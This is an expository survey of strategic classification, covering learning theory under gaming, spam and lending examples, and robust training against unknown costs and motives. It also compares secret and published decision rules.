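Under a separable cost, moving between any two states has zero cost in at least one direction. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) calls this assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. It gives the example of two students, one with an average grade of 85 and an SAT score of 1500, the other with 95 and 1300. Each would have to work to match the other's record because they are good at different things, yet a separable cost lets at least one of them do it without effort.

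Hardt and colleagues partly relax the assumption of a separable cost by extending their method to subjects who choose the lowest-cost of $k$ ways to change, each with its own separable cost. Jury then publishes $k$ thresholds, and a subject has to meet all of them. With $m$ records, the time needed to check the combinations of thresholds grows roughly as $m^k$, so a thousand records and three ways to change mean about a billion combinations. Every cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of $k$ separable costs for some $k$, but that $k$ may be enormous.

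Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for general costs, even if the cost is a *metric*, which means that a change costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Their proof uses only two costs, 1.5, which a subject will accept, and 2.5, which a subject won't. When Jury accepts one set of features, she admits everybody who can reach it at an acceptable cost. In the population they construct, she can admit each group of qualified subjects by accepting any of several sets of features, but each of these also admits some unqualified people. She does best if the sets she accepts keep admitting the *same* unqualified people. Finding such a combination is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

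More data would not help, because the theorem holds even if Jury knows the correct label of every member of the population. The theorem concerns getting within a margin of the optimum that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not exclude a fast method that always comes within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.

### Review spam on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 "tips", short user reviews of places on the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of which were spam. Of the 60 recorded features, they kept the 15 most informative and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1. They set the cost of changing each feature by hand. Since almost any feature of a tip is technically easy to change, they based the costs on how much revenue the spammer would lose by changing it.

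| Cost per unit | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 to decrease | links, phone numbers, email addresses, other contact details, digits; the place's rating and its number of tips |
| 1 to increase | followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, two automatic scores of the text |
| 0.1 to increase | words, distinct words, capital letters, tips by the same user |

A spammer can easily pad a tip with extra words, but a tip without its link or phone number won't sell anything, and a tip on an unpopular place's page will have few readers.

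With a linear cost like this, the algorithm's classifier is a threshold on a weighted sum of the features, with the cost coefficients as weights. The labelled tips determine only the threshold. The classifier therefore depends heavily on the cost coefficients, which Hardt and colleagues admit are rather arbitrary.

They tested how much this matters by giving the algorithm the wrong costs. The simulated subjects' true cost included a non-separable squared-distance term, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, that the algorithm ignored. Random noise also turned the algorithm's cost coefficients away from the true ones, by about 23 degrees in one test. The distance subjects were willing to move varied from half a standard deviation to three. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine trained as if nobody would respond, a method earlier work had found accurate on these data.

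Hardt and colleagues report that their classifier was more accurate than the support vector machine even when subjects gamed only a little and the assumed costs were far from the true ones. They also tried a hybrid that mixes the cost coefficients with the support vector machine's weights, reasoning that a good classifier's score is fairly hard to fake. The hybrid was even more accurate over a wide range of settings. This result is plausible because mixing lets the labelled tips influence the weights again.

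The deliberate errors make this a more demanding test than the one on Ling-Spam, where the simulated spammer had exactly the costs that the filter's designers assumed. Still, all the responses were computed, and no actual spammer took part. The model also assumes that honest reviewers respond and face the same costs, although those costs describe a spammer's lost revenue.

### A rule that looks bad on the old data

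Hardt and colleagues allowed Jury any classifier. Developers usually choose from a limited class, such as linear classifiers, by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means picking the one with the fewest errors on the training data. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) uses an example with three profiles to show how badly this method can perform. The paper records only which profiles each subject can present and leaves out the cost of each move, since with two possible decisions a move is either worth making or not.

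Half of the subjects have profile A and are unqualified, and the other half have profile B and are qualified. Nobody has profile C. A subject with profile A can pass as B but not as C, and a subject with profile B can pass as C.

| Rule | Error on the old data | Error after subjects respond |
|---|---|---|
| Accept B, reject A | 0 | 50% |
| Accept only C | 50% | 0 |

Empirical risk minimisation picks a rule that accepts B, and every A then presents as B. The rule that works accepts only a profile that nobody in the training data has, and on those data it is no more accurate than chance. Similarly, if applied to the old records as they stood, the lender's threshold of 0.75 would have refused every qualified applicant between 0.5 and 0.75, an error of 25%.

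Zhang and Conitzer's remedy is to replace each old case with the best profile the subject could have presented to the rule under consideration, and then count errors. They call this *incentive-aware empirical risk minimisation*. Sundaram and colleagues use the same idea but call it *strategic empirical risk minimisation*.

Both successful rules depend on reach that does not chain. If A could also pass as C, any rule that let B in would let A in too. Zhang and Conitzer show that when reach does chain, the decision maker loses nothing by considering only *incentive-compatible* classifiers, under which nobody can gain by presenting anything but their true features. Their example is a customer who has to prove her savings with a bank statement. She can hide money by moving it to another account for a few days, but she can't show money she doesn't have. A lender who wants savings as collateral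 can therefore still rely on the statement, but a charity that wants to serve only people with low savings can't, because everybody who wants its help will present a low balance.

Restricting the choice to incentive-compatible classifiers also protects against overfitting. Zhang and Conitzer give a bound on the number of examples needed that does not depend on the class of classifiers, which is impossible in ordinary learning. If one person can imitate another, a rule that nobody can game must give the first person a decision at least as good as the second's, and this leaves the rule less freedom to fit chance patterns.

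Whether 0.75 is a good threshold depends on what counts as an error. Podimata describes a measure by Tosca Lechner and Ruth Urner that also penalises a rule for every subject, qualified or not, who would be refused if they reported truthfully but could get in by misreporting. By that measure the lender's error is 25% at both 0.75 and 0.5, and no threshold has a lower error.

### How many examples strategic learning needs

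Learning theorists measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can accept the lower-scoring of two applicants and refuse the higher-scoring one. The number of examples needed to learn a class grows in proportion to its VC dimension.

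When subjects respond, the combinations that matter are those of the final decisions. Sundaram and colleagues define the *strategic VC dimension* as the largest number of subjects for whom the class can produce every combination of decisions after they have responded. If it is $d$, then a sample of size

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left[d \log\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

is enough, where $C$ is a fixed constant.

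This dimension can be much larger than the ordinary one. In a simplified version of a construction by Sundaram and colleagues, there are three applicants and eight certificates, and each rule accepts the holders of one certificate. The ordinary VC dimension is 1, since no rule accepts two different certificates. But each certificate is available to a different subset of the applicants, from none of them to all three. The decision maker can therefore admit any subset by choosing which certificate to accept, so the dimension after responses is 3. With thirty applicants and enough certificates, it would be 30. The increase comes entirely from what the applicants can do, since the rules are as simple as before.

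Linear classifiers on $n$ features have an ordinary VC dimension of $n+1$. Sundaram and colleagues prove that their strategic VC dimension is also at most $n+1$ if a given change costs the same wherever a subject starts. If the cost depends on the starting point, the strategic dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no sample size gives a guarantee for every population. Separable costs can also depend on the starting point, but Hardt and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting only a threshold to the cost score instead of a linear classifier to the features.

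Sundaram and colleagues also let subjects differ in what they want. Each subject places a value $r$ on being accepted, which may be negative. If $r = 1$ for everybody, all subjects want to be accepted, like the loan applicants. If $r$ is positive for the unqualified and negative for the qualified, the result is adversarial classification, in which a creditworthy applicant tries to be refused. Preferences can also be mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who could work from home might want an official rule to select them for a test, while people who would lose their pay in quarantine might hope not to be selected.

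The bound of $n+1$ holds for any such mixture, but the computation gets harder. When costs are the same from every starting point, Sundaram and colleagues have a fast method for cases where every unqualified subject wants acceptance more than any qualified subject does. These include the adversarial case, which is bad for the lender's accuracy but one of the easier ones to compute. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with general preferences.

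Strategic behaviour can make a learnable class unlearnable in some models but not in others. Podimata reports later results in which every learnable class stays learnable. In these results, the possible changes are represented by a *manipulation graph*, which links each profile to those a subject can present instead. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives a counterexample outside that setting, an extremely simple class with a very simple cost function that no amount of data is enough to learn. The results are compatible if, as seems likely, the difference lies in how many alternatives each subject has. The certificates suggest why that number matters, since the number of certificates has to double with each additional applicant.

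### Training through the response

None of this theory gives a developer a program to run on a large data set. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, observed that algorithms for strategic classification were not in widespread use, and they set out to train classifiers by following gradients, as developers do elsewhere in machine learning. Their objective is the strategic empirical risk,

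$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^m L\big(f(\Delta_f(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

where $L$ is a smooth loss such as cross-entropy and $y_i$ is the correct label. The classifier appears twice, as it did in $\mathrm{Err}(f, D(f))$.

The difficulty is that best responses jump. In the lending example, an applicant at 0.30 moves to 0.54 if that is the threshold but stays at 0.30 if the threshold is 0.56. At the jump there is no slope to follow. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore pretend that subjects face a smooth decision. Instead of the sign of the score $z$, the simulated subject receives

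$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau + 1)^2 + 1} - \tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau - 1)^2 + 1},$$

which rises gradually from −1 to 1, and more steeply the smaller $\tau$ is. They chose this curve because it is the sum of a convex and a concave part. A solver can replace the convex part by a straight line, find the best response to the simplified payoff, draw a new line at that point, and repeat until the answer settles. The training program then calculates how the answer would shift if the classifier's weights changed slightly.

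With this approach, a bank that issues credit cards and uses the number of cards as a feature can adjust how hard manipulation is along with the classifier, by making its cards harder to get. A developer can also add a penalty for rules that are hard on subjects. According to Levanon and Rosenfeld, this reduces accuracy only slightly because the game is not zero-sum.

Podimata notes that the method has no theoretical guarantees and doubts the smoothing, because in many of the settings that motivate strategic classification the decision maker's loss has no smooth form once subjects respond. The method also requires the score to be linear in whatever the subjects can change. A neural network meets this requirement only if its non-linear layers process features that nobody can alter, or if one assumes that subjects' effort depends on how far they move in the network's internal representation,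 which is an odd assumption about loan applicants.

For linear classifiers, a developer may not need to compute subjects' responses. The follow-up by Levanon and Rosenfeld, *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), supplies a loss function that doesn't require them, according to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026). This can work because, if every subject will move up to a distance $\rho$ and the classifier has weights $w$, each can raise their score by up to $\rho\lVert w\rVert$. Training can allow for that amount directly, just as the lender allowed for 0.25.

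### Neural networks and the full effect of an update

With a non-linear classifier, the reach differs from place to place, and the best response has no formula. The usual approximation has a simulated subject maximise the raw score minus the cost. This misrepresents what subjects want, since an applicant who has just passed the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. With a linear classifier and a squared-distance cost, the approximation moves everybody by the same amount in the same direction, however far they are from the boundary. As a result, some subjects move further than they need to, and others stop short of a boundary they could have crossed.

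Geary and colleagues start instead from a rational subject, who looks for the lowest-cost change that secures acceptance, provided its cost is less than 2. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the features and adjusting two penalties, one for failing to reach acceptance and one for exceeding the cost limit. If the features it finds still break either condition, it leaves the subject's original features unchanged.

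Because of that last check, the algorithm counts a case as gamed only if a rational subject could have gamed it. So if two methods both pass the check, the one that finds more such cases is closer to the truth. Geary and colleagues compared the methods on nine data sets, with a linear classifier and a neural network for each, and the new method found more cases in 17 of the 18 comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, a public set of loan data, the old method found that the network could be gamed in 5.0% of cases, and the new one found 20.9%. The old method had therefore made the network look more robust than it was, much as weak attacks had done for image classifiers.

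A better response can improve training in two ways. The simpler way is to compute the responses, hold them fixed while updating the network, and repeat, as if both sides chose at the same time. But this ignores how applicants react to the update. If the lender moves its threshold from 0.60 to 0.61, nearly all the applicants who had gathered at 0.60 will move to 0.61. Geary and colleagues therefore also compute the *total gradient*, which adds the effect of the new weights on the responses.

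The table compares four ways of training networks with two hidden layers. It shows the percentage of decisions that were correct after subjects had responded, with the two response methods combined to make the simulated subjects as capable as possible.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Fixed responses, old method | Fixed responses, new method | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
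| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

In experiments by Geary and colleagues, the total gradient came first on six data sets, tied with ordinary training on one, came last on the HR data, and fell more than 21 points behind the simpler method on the mobile data. These results are more mixed than their statement that it consistently outperformed the other methods. Where it beat ordinary training, the gain was between one and five points, which is within the margin of error on some of the smaller data sets.

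The column for the old method may matter more to a developer. On six of the nine data sets, training against badly simulated subjects left the network less accurate than ignoring strategic behaviour, and on the bank customers it was 13 points less accurate. All of these figures assume that every case wants the positive label and that the penalty for changing its features depends on squared distance. That is a guess even for borrowers, and the first assumption cannot hold for water samples, which have no preferences.

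## Robustness when the subject's aims or costs are uncertain

The lender could set its threshold at 0.75 because it knew that every applicant wanted the loan and that nobody would raise their score by more than 0.25. Most decision makers can rule out some motives and costs, but they don't know which of the remaining ones apply.

### A set of plausible motives

Ehrenberg and colleagues build this partial knowledge into training. They describe an opponent's motive by a table $u(y, y')$ of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which is the opponent's gain when a case of class $y$ gets the answer $y'$. The opponent may make any change within a limit $\Delta$, as in adversarial robustness, but chooses the one that brings the highest gain:

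$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} u\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The decision maker collects the motives that seem plausible in an *incentive uncertainty set* $U$ and prepares for the worst of them:

$$\min_f \; \max_{u \in U} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x+\delta_u),\, y\big)\right].$$

*Strategic robustness* is accuracy against this worst opponent in the set.

If $U$ contains every possible table, the worst one gives the opponent a gain of 1 for every wrong answer and nothing for the right one. An opponent with that motive causes an error whenever a permitted change can cause one, which is the most damage any opponent can do, so the objective is the same as in adversarial training. If $U$ contains only a table of zeros, the opponent has no motive and, by assumption, leaves the input alone, which gives ordinary training. For any other set, the lowest achievable error lies between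 the values for these two cases, provided that no opponent gains from a right answer.

Loan applicants do not meet that condition, because a qualified applicant gains from being correctly accepted, but the objective still makes sense for them. If the lender's set of possible aims contains only the wish to get the loan, a threshold of 0.75 makes no errors. If the set also includes the aim of an adversary who profits from every error, the lender can no longer guarantee an error rate below 50%.

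The situation often suggests which aims to leave out. Sellers in an online market want their goods to look better than they are, never worse. An impostor wants a higher security clearance. Someone who tampers with road signs gains more from changing "stop" to "yield" than from changing one rule about turns to another.

Training is the same as adversarial training except for the inner attack. Instead of lowering the probability of the correct class, the attack considers the classes that a possible opponent might want and raises the probability of the one that is easiest to reach. A large set of possible opponents need not take much longer to search. With ten classes, there are about 3.5 billion opponents who want one particular wrong answer for each class, but each image has only one correct class, so the program has only nine wrong answers to try on it.

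### What knowing the motive was worth

The ten categories of CIFAR-10 are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Ehrenberg and colleagues used this division to define two sets of opponents. Opponents in the first set gain only from errors within a group, such as labelling a dog as a cat, and those in the second gain only from errors across groups, such as labelling a dog as a truck. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet18 classified correctly after each kind of training.

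| Training | Unaltered images | Within-group attack | Cross-group attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Strategic, within-group | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Strategic, cross-group | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Strategic training scored 6 points higher than adversarial training against opponents who want cross-group errors and 5.3 points higher on unaltered images, but 12.1 points lower under unrestricted attack. If every image is attacked, the two methods perform equally when about a third of the attackers are unrestricted, so a developer should be at least two-thirds sure that attackers want cross-group errors before relying on strategic training.

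The within-group results are much less impressive. Unrestricted attacks already produce mostly within-group errors, because it is easier to make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat than for a truck, so the developer learns little from ruling out cross-group errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, about 95% of the possible errors cross groups, and the cross-group set gained almost nothing (26.2% against 25.6% with ResNet18, and 20.2% against 20.5% with another network).

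The more exactly the developer knows the opponent's aim, the more that knowledge helps. When the opponent wanted one particular wrong answer for each class and the developer knew which, ResNet18 classified 76.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 68.6% after adversarial training. It also classified 90.6% of unaltered images correctly, close to the 93.1% for a network with no defence.

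Opponents who rank the classes and want to move up are the most like loan applicants. Strategic training scored 61.0% against them, and adversarial training scored 58.5%. All these opponents were simulated, and real attackers on image classifiers may not have such simple motives.

### Guessing the motive wrongly

A narrower set of assumed motives makes the model more accurate but is more likely to leave out the true one. Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the developer hedge by training against the expected opponent with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and against a randomly chosen other opponent with probability $\varepsilon$.

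They tried this with opponents who each want one wrong answer per class. When the guess was right, hedged training beat adversarial training even at $\varepsilon = 0.8$. When the guess was wrong and the actual opponent was the one the network handled worst, a larger $\varepsilon$ helped. But even $\varepsilon = 1$ left the network less robust than adversarial training did, as expected, because a random choice prepares the network for the average opponent, not the worst one. The hedge did better when the developer guessed the wrong targets but was right that the opponent wanted cross-group errors. In that case, the gap with adversarial training closed at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.7 for the easiest opponent to defend against.

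A cleverer opponent might find out which errors the developer chose not to defend against, and cause those. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with a network called VGG. After training against cross-group errors, it classified only 23.8% of images correctly when the opponent aimed for within-group errors, about half the 46.4% that an adversarially trained network managed. After training against within-group errors, it scored 48.5% when the opponent switched to cross-group errors, compared with 56.8% for the adversarially trained network. Both strategically trained networks still did better than an ordinary network, which got almost every image wrong.

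Past attacks may reveal an attacker's motive. In a simulation, the wrong answers that attackers obtained from an undefended network always revealed their targets. With an adversarially trained network, many attacks failed, and for opponents with one target per class the answers revealed the target in only 54% of cases. Counting the most frequent answers still recovered 90% of the targets. An analyst who could also see exactly how the attacker had changed each image recovered all of them, but this requires the original image, which an operator will seldom have.

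### Unknown manipulation costs

A lender can easily guess loan applicants' aims, but it is much harder to know what a higher score costs them. Suppose the lender knows only that raising a score costs between 4 and 8 per unit, and that this cost is the same for everyone. Applicants will then raise their scores by at most $r$, their *reach*, which is between 0.125 and 0.25. A threshold $t$ admits everyone whose original score is above $t - r$, so the error is $|t - r - 0.5|$.

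| Threshold | Error if reach is 0.125 | Error if reach is 0.25 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.625 | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.667 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.6875 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 0 | 12.5% |

The best threshold is 0.625 for the shorter reach and 0.75 for the longer one. A threshold halfway between them, 0.6875, keeps the error to at most 6.25%, and any other threshold has a higher worst-case error. Using the midpoint of the costs, 6 per unit, gives a threshold of 0.667 and a worst-case error of 8.3%, because reach is not proportional to cost. The lender would make no errors if it knew the cost, so the 6.25% is due entirely to that uncertainty.

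In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) argue that the field takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law by assuming a known cost, since much of the difficulty for policymakers is that they cannot tell how people will respond. They assume that the decision maker has only one attempt, because a regulator may be unable to try out a series of financial rules, and a school that experiments on its pupils may harm them.

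The table shows why a cautious guess is not enough. A lender who assumes the lowest cost, and therefore the longest reach, publishes a threshold of 0.75. If the true reach is 0.125, it refuses qualified applicants with original scores between 0.5 and 0.625, who would have raised their scores enough to pass a lower threshold. A spam filter's designer may be right to overestimate the spammer, but a lender wants some of the applicants who raise their scores to pass.

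### How much a small mistake about costs can matter

In the lending example, scores are spread evenly, so misjudging the reach by 0.01 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. The same mistake can do more damage when scores are clustered. Suppose half of the applicants score 0.49 and are unqualified, and the other half score 0.51 and are qualified. If the true reach is 0.25, any threshold above 0.74 and up to 0.76 classifies every applicant correctly. A lender who believes the reach is 0.22 will choose a threshold above 0.71 and up to 0.73 and accept every unqualified applicant, while one who believes it is 0.28 will reject every qualified applicant, so either mistake produces a 50% error rate.

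Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a population like this exists for any two different costs in a broad class, however close together they are. Each cost has a linear classifier that makes no errors. But every classifier that is perfect under the first cost has an error of $\varepsilon$ under the second, where $\varepsilon$ can be any number up to one half, and every classifier that is perfect under the second has an error of $1-\varepsilon$ under the first. Preparing for a set of costs does not help in such a population. In the example, no threshold works for reaches of both 0.22 and 0.25, so the best guarantee over the two is still 50%.

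The theorem lets somebody choose the population to suit the mistake. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also study a more ordinary case, with two equally large classes, each normally distributed with spread $\sigma$ around a centre at distance $m$ from the boundary. If the decision maker misjudges by $e$ how far subjects will move towards the boundary, the error rises by

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \frac12\left[\Phi\left(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

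where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ spreads above its centre. With $m = 2\sigma$, a mistake of one spread adds 5.7 percentage points and a mistake of two spreads adds 22.7.

Mistakes about cost matter most for low-cost features, because reach depends on the inverse of the cost. If a subject will spend up to 1, a mistake of 0.05 about a cost of 4 per unit changes the reach by about 0.003 units. The same mistake about a cost of 0.10 can double the reach, from 10 units to 20.

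### Training against a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to choose a set $C$ of plausible costs and minimise the loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_w \; \max_{c \in C} \; R^c(w),$$

where $R^c(w)$ is the average loss of the linear classifier with weights $w$ when subjects respond at cost $c$. The subjects still pursue their own aims. The imagined adversary in this problem picks only the cost.

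The calculation is manageable because a cost affects the result through a single number. In the commonest case, where cost grows with ordinary distance but each feature $i$ has its own price $\sigma_i$, a subject who will spend up to $u_*$ can raise their score by at most

$$u_* \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

To find the worst cost for a given classifier, the algorithm only needs to search the possible values of this number. The largest value is not always the worst, because a bigger rise also helps qualified subjects. The loss changes linearly between a limited number of corner points, so the algorithm can sort these points and check each one. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under the worst cost, finds the new worst cost, and repeats.

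The loss used in place of the error is not convex, so small steps could lead to a poor solution. Adding a penalty proportional to the largest possible rise in score makes the problem convex. The algorithm then provably approaches the best solution of the penalised problem, and taking four times as many steps halves the bound on the remaining gap.

All of this work is theoretical, and the guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, subjects who respond rationally, and true costs inside $C$. It bounds the error only indirectly, through the substitute loss. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually if the true cost were outside $C$. It does in the lending example, where the threshold of 0.6875 would have an error of 11.25% if the reach turned out to be 0.30. Widening $C$ makes it more likely to contain the true cost but weakens the guarantee.

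### Costs that the rule itself changes

A set of possible costs fixed in advance may still omit the true ones, because the decision rule can change what gaming costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, the demand for test preparation and its price fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) study a university that foresees such effects.

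Their university chooses a rule in each of two years. It knows this year's cost $c_0$. Next year's cost will come from a set $C(w)$ that depends on this year's weights $w$, and the university will learn it before choosing next year's weights $w'$. It therefore solves

$$\min_w \left[ R^{c_0}(w) + \max_{c \in C(w)} \; \min_{w'} R^{c}(w') \right].$$

The exact problem took almost five hours to solve in a small test, so the researchers replaced it with an approximation that took about 12 seconds. Its solutions had a loss 24.5% above the optimum on average.

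They tested the method on 100 simulated applicants a year, with test scores and numbers of activities drawn from published American statistics. The baseline is a university that accounts for gaming each year but ignores the effect of its rule on next year's costs.

| | University with foresight | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Unqualified applicants who altered their features, both years | 15.7 | 41.1 |
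| Qualified applicants who altered their features, both years | 23.7 | 11.0 |

Foresight led to about one more error in the first year and 16 fewer in the second, mainly because the first rule made later gaming harder. Part of the burden fell on qualified applicants, more than twice as many of whom had to alter their features, nearly all in the first year.

These gains depend on how costs respond to the rule, which Alhanouti and colleagues had to assume. In their simulation, putting more weight on a feature allows its cost to fall further the next year. In the story of test preparation, the effect is reversed, and putting less weight on tests makes preparation cheaper. Either could happen, since heavy demand may raise tutors' fees at first and later lower them by attracting more tutors. A university that got the direction wrong could make gaming easier.

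### Putting probabilities on the opponent

Every set discussed so far gives full weight to each motive or cost inside it, however unlikely, and none to those outside it. *Adversarial risk analysis* replaces the set with probabilities. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes an analyst who states her beliefs about the opponent's aims, abilities and way of reasoning, uses them to work out how likely each of the opponent's actions is, and picks the response with the highest expected payoff.

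Adversarial risk analysis began as a reply to game theory's assumption of *common knowledge*, under which each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues find this assumption hard to defend in security, where opponents try to conceal this information. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds the objection that game-theoretic solutions are too conservative. Adversarial risk analysis drops the common knowledge assumption and solves the problem for one side only.

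Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, apply the method to the spam game of 2004. In that game, the operator's sum over the possible originals of a message $x'$ counted each one either fully or not at all, because the operator could calculate exactly what the spammer would do. Naveiro and colleagues give each original a weight:

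$$P(x' \mid +) = \sum_x P(x \to x')\, P(x \mid +),$$

where $P(x \to x')$ is the probability that a spammer whose original message is $x$ will send $x'$. To estimate it, the program draws a random spammer, with a random gain from delivery, cost per word, taste for risk and belief about the filter. It works out the disguise that this spammer would choose, and repeats the exercise, say, a thousand times. The weight is the share of draws in which $x$ becomes $x'$. The 2004 filter could be beaten by spam whose sender had not bothered with a disguise. This one keeps some suspicion of such spam as long as some of the random spammers would leave it as it is.

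They tested the filter on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word to each message. According to Rios Insua and colleagues, this attack lowers the accuracy of plain naive Bayes on the same data from 88.6% to 76.1%. The new filter stayed above 90%, higher than plain naive Bayes scored without an attack. But the simulated spammer's gains and costs were set to the averages of the values assumed in the filter's design, so the filter correctly treated undisguised mail as probably legitimate.

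In a further test, the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed from the expected ones. When the difference was small, a filter designed as if the spammer's beliefs were known did about as well as the probabilistic filter, and better than a probabilistic filter designed with too much uncertainty about them. The probabilistic filter did better when the difference was large, and its accuracy never fell below 87%.

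### Preparing for the worst or for the likely

In the lending example, suppose the lender thinks there is a 90% chance that the reach is 0.25 and a 10% chance that it is 0.125. A threshold of 0.75 minimizes the expected error, at 1.25%, but the error is 12.5% if the reach turns out to be 0.125. The minimax threshold of 0.6875 has an error of 6.25% in either case. If the lender instead considers every reach between 0.125 and 0.25 equally likely, the minimax threshold also minimizes the expected error.

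Those who prefer probabilities can object that worst-case planning wastes effort on opponents who hardly exist. Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case spam filter did worse on real email than filters that modelled senders as having their own aims. But the probabilities are hard to estimate, because the designer's estimate of the spammer depends on what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends in turn on what the spammer thinks the designer believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop when they run out of information and make a neutral assumption beyond that point. The calculation is also slow. A message that contains 20 of the 54 words has 21 possible originals if the spammer adds at most one word, so a thousand draws for each means 21,000 simulated decisions to classify one email. Allowing up to two added words raises this to 211,000, though sampling a fraction of the originals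 reduces the work.

A designer who guards against the worst case in a set of possibilities doesn't need to know their probabilities, and the guarantee holds for every member of the set, including one that an opponent chooses on purpose. This matters most for motives and methods of attack. A spammer who discovers that a filter's designer thought some disguise unlikely can start using it, so relying on the estimated probability makes it wrong. A loan applicant, by contrast, cannot change the cost of getting a higher score in order to defeat the lender's forecast. Guarding against the worst cost therefore protects the lender only from its own ignorance, and a lender with good evidence about costs loses accuracy by ignoring it. The lender might still choose the guarantee if a single bad year could ruin it.

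## Secret rules and random rules

So far the lender has published its threshold and applicants have worked out how far to raise their scores. The lender could instead keep the threshold secret. Or it could publish a rule that decides some cases by chance, so that a higher score only improves an applicant's chance of a loan. Security engineers generally distrust secrecy but rely on randomness, for example in airport patrols.

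### Secrecy as a defence

The distrust of secret rules goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system may depend on a small secret such as a key, but not on the secrecy of its design. An owner can restore protection by replacing a leaked key, but has to design a new system if the whole design leaks.

If a lender's secret threshold leaks, the lender can't simply replace it with a random one, as it could a cryptographic key, because the threshold also determines who gets a loan. Outsiders also try to work out secret rules. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a project in which members of the public donated their data to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a German credit score.

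In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many test messages a spammer has to send through a filter to find a disguise that requires little change to the spam. For linear filters, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the filter records which words are present and every change counts equally, the spammer can always find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest one.

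The spammer can get past the filter without reconstructing it. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a particular word can ever affect such a filter's decision. An operator might therefore keep much of the filter secret and still fail to stop the spam.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with a simulated spammer who could guess ordinary English words but knew none of the filters' weights. The spammer never found a starting point in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In the other runs, more than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. The typical attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list of words. An operator might notice that many messages, but Lowd and Meek designed their method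 to be easy to analyse and thought a spammer could manage with far fewer.

### The price of opacity

Loan applicants cannot apply 9,000 times, but they can ask their friends who got a loan. Ghalme and colleagues model this by giving each subject a sample of past cases with the decisions. From these the subject estimates the secret classifier $f$ and responds to the estimate $\hat f$. If $e(f, \hat f)$ is the error of $f$ when subjects respond to $\hat f$, the *price of opacity* is

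$$\mathrm{POP} = e(f, \hat f) - e(f, f).$$

When it is positive, the decision maker would have made fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

In the lending example, an error of 0.01 in what applicants believe can change the result completely:

| What applicants believe | Error with a secret threshold of 0.5 | Error with a secret threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| They know nothing and do not respond | 0 | 25% |
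| A threshold 0.01 too low | 0 | 25% |
| The true threshold | 25% | 0 |
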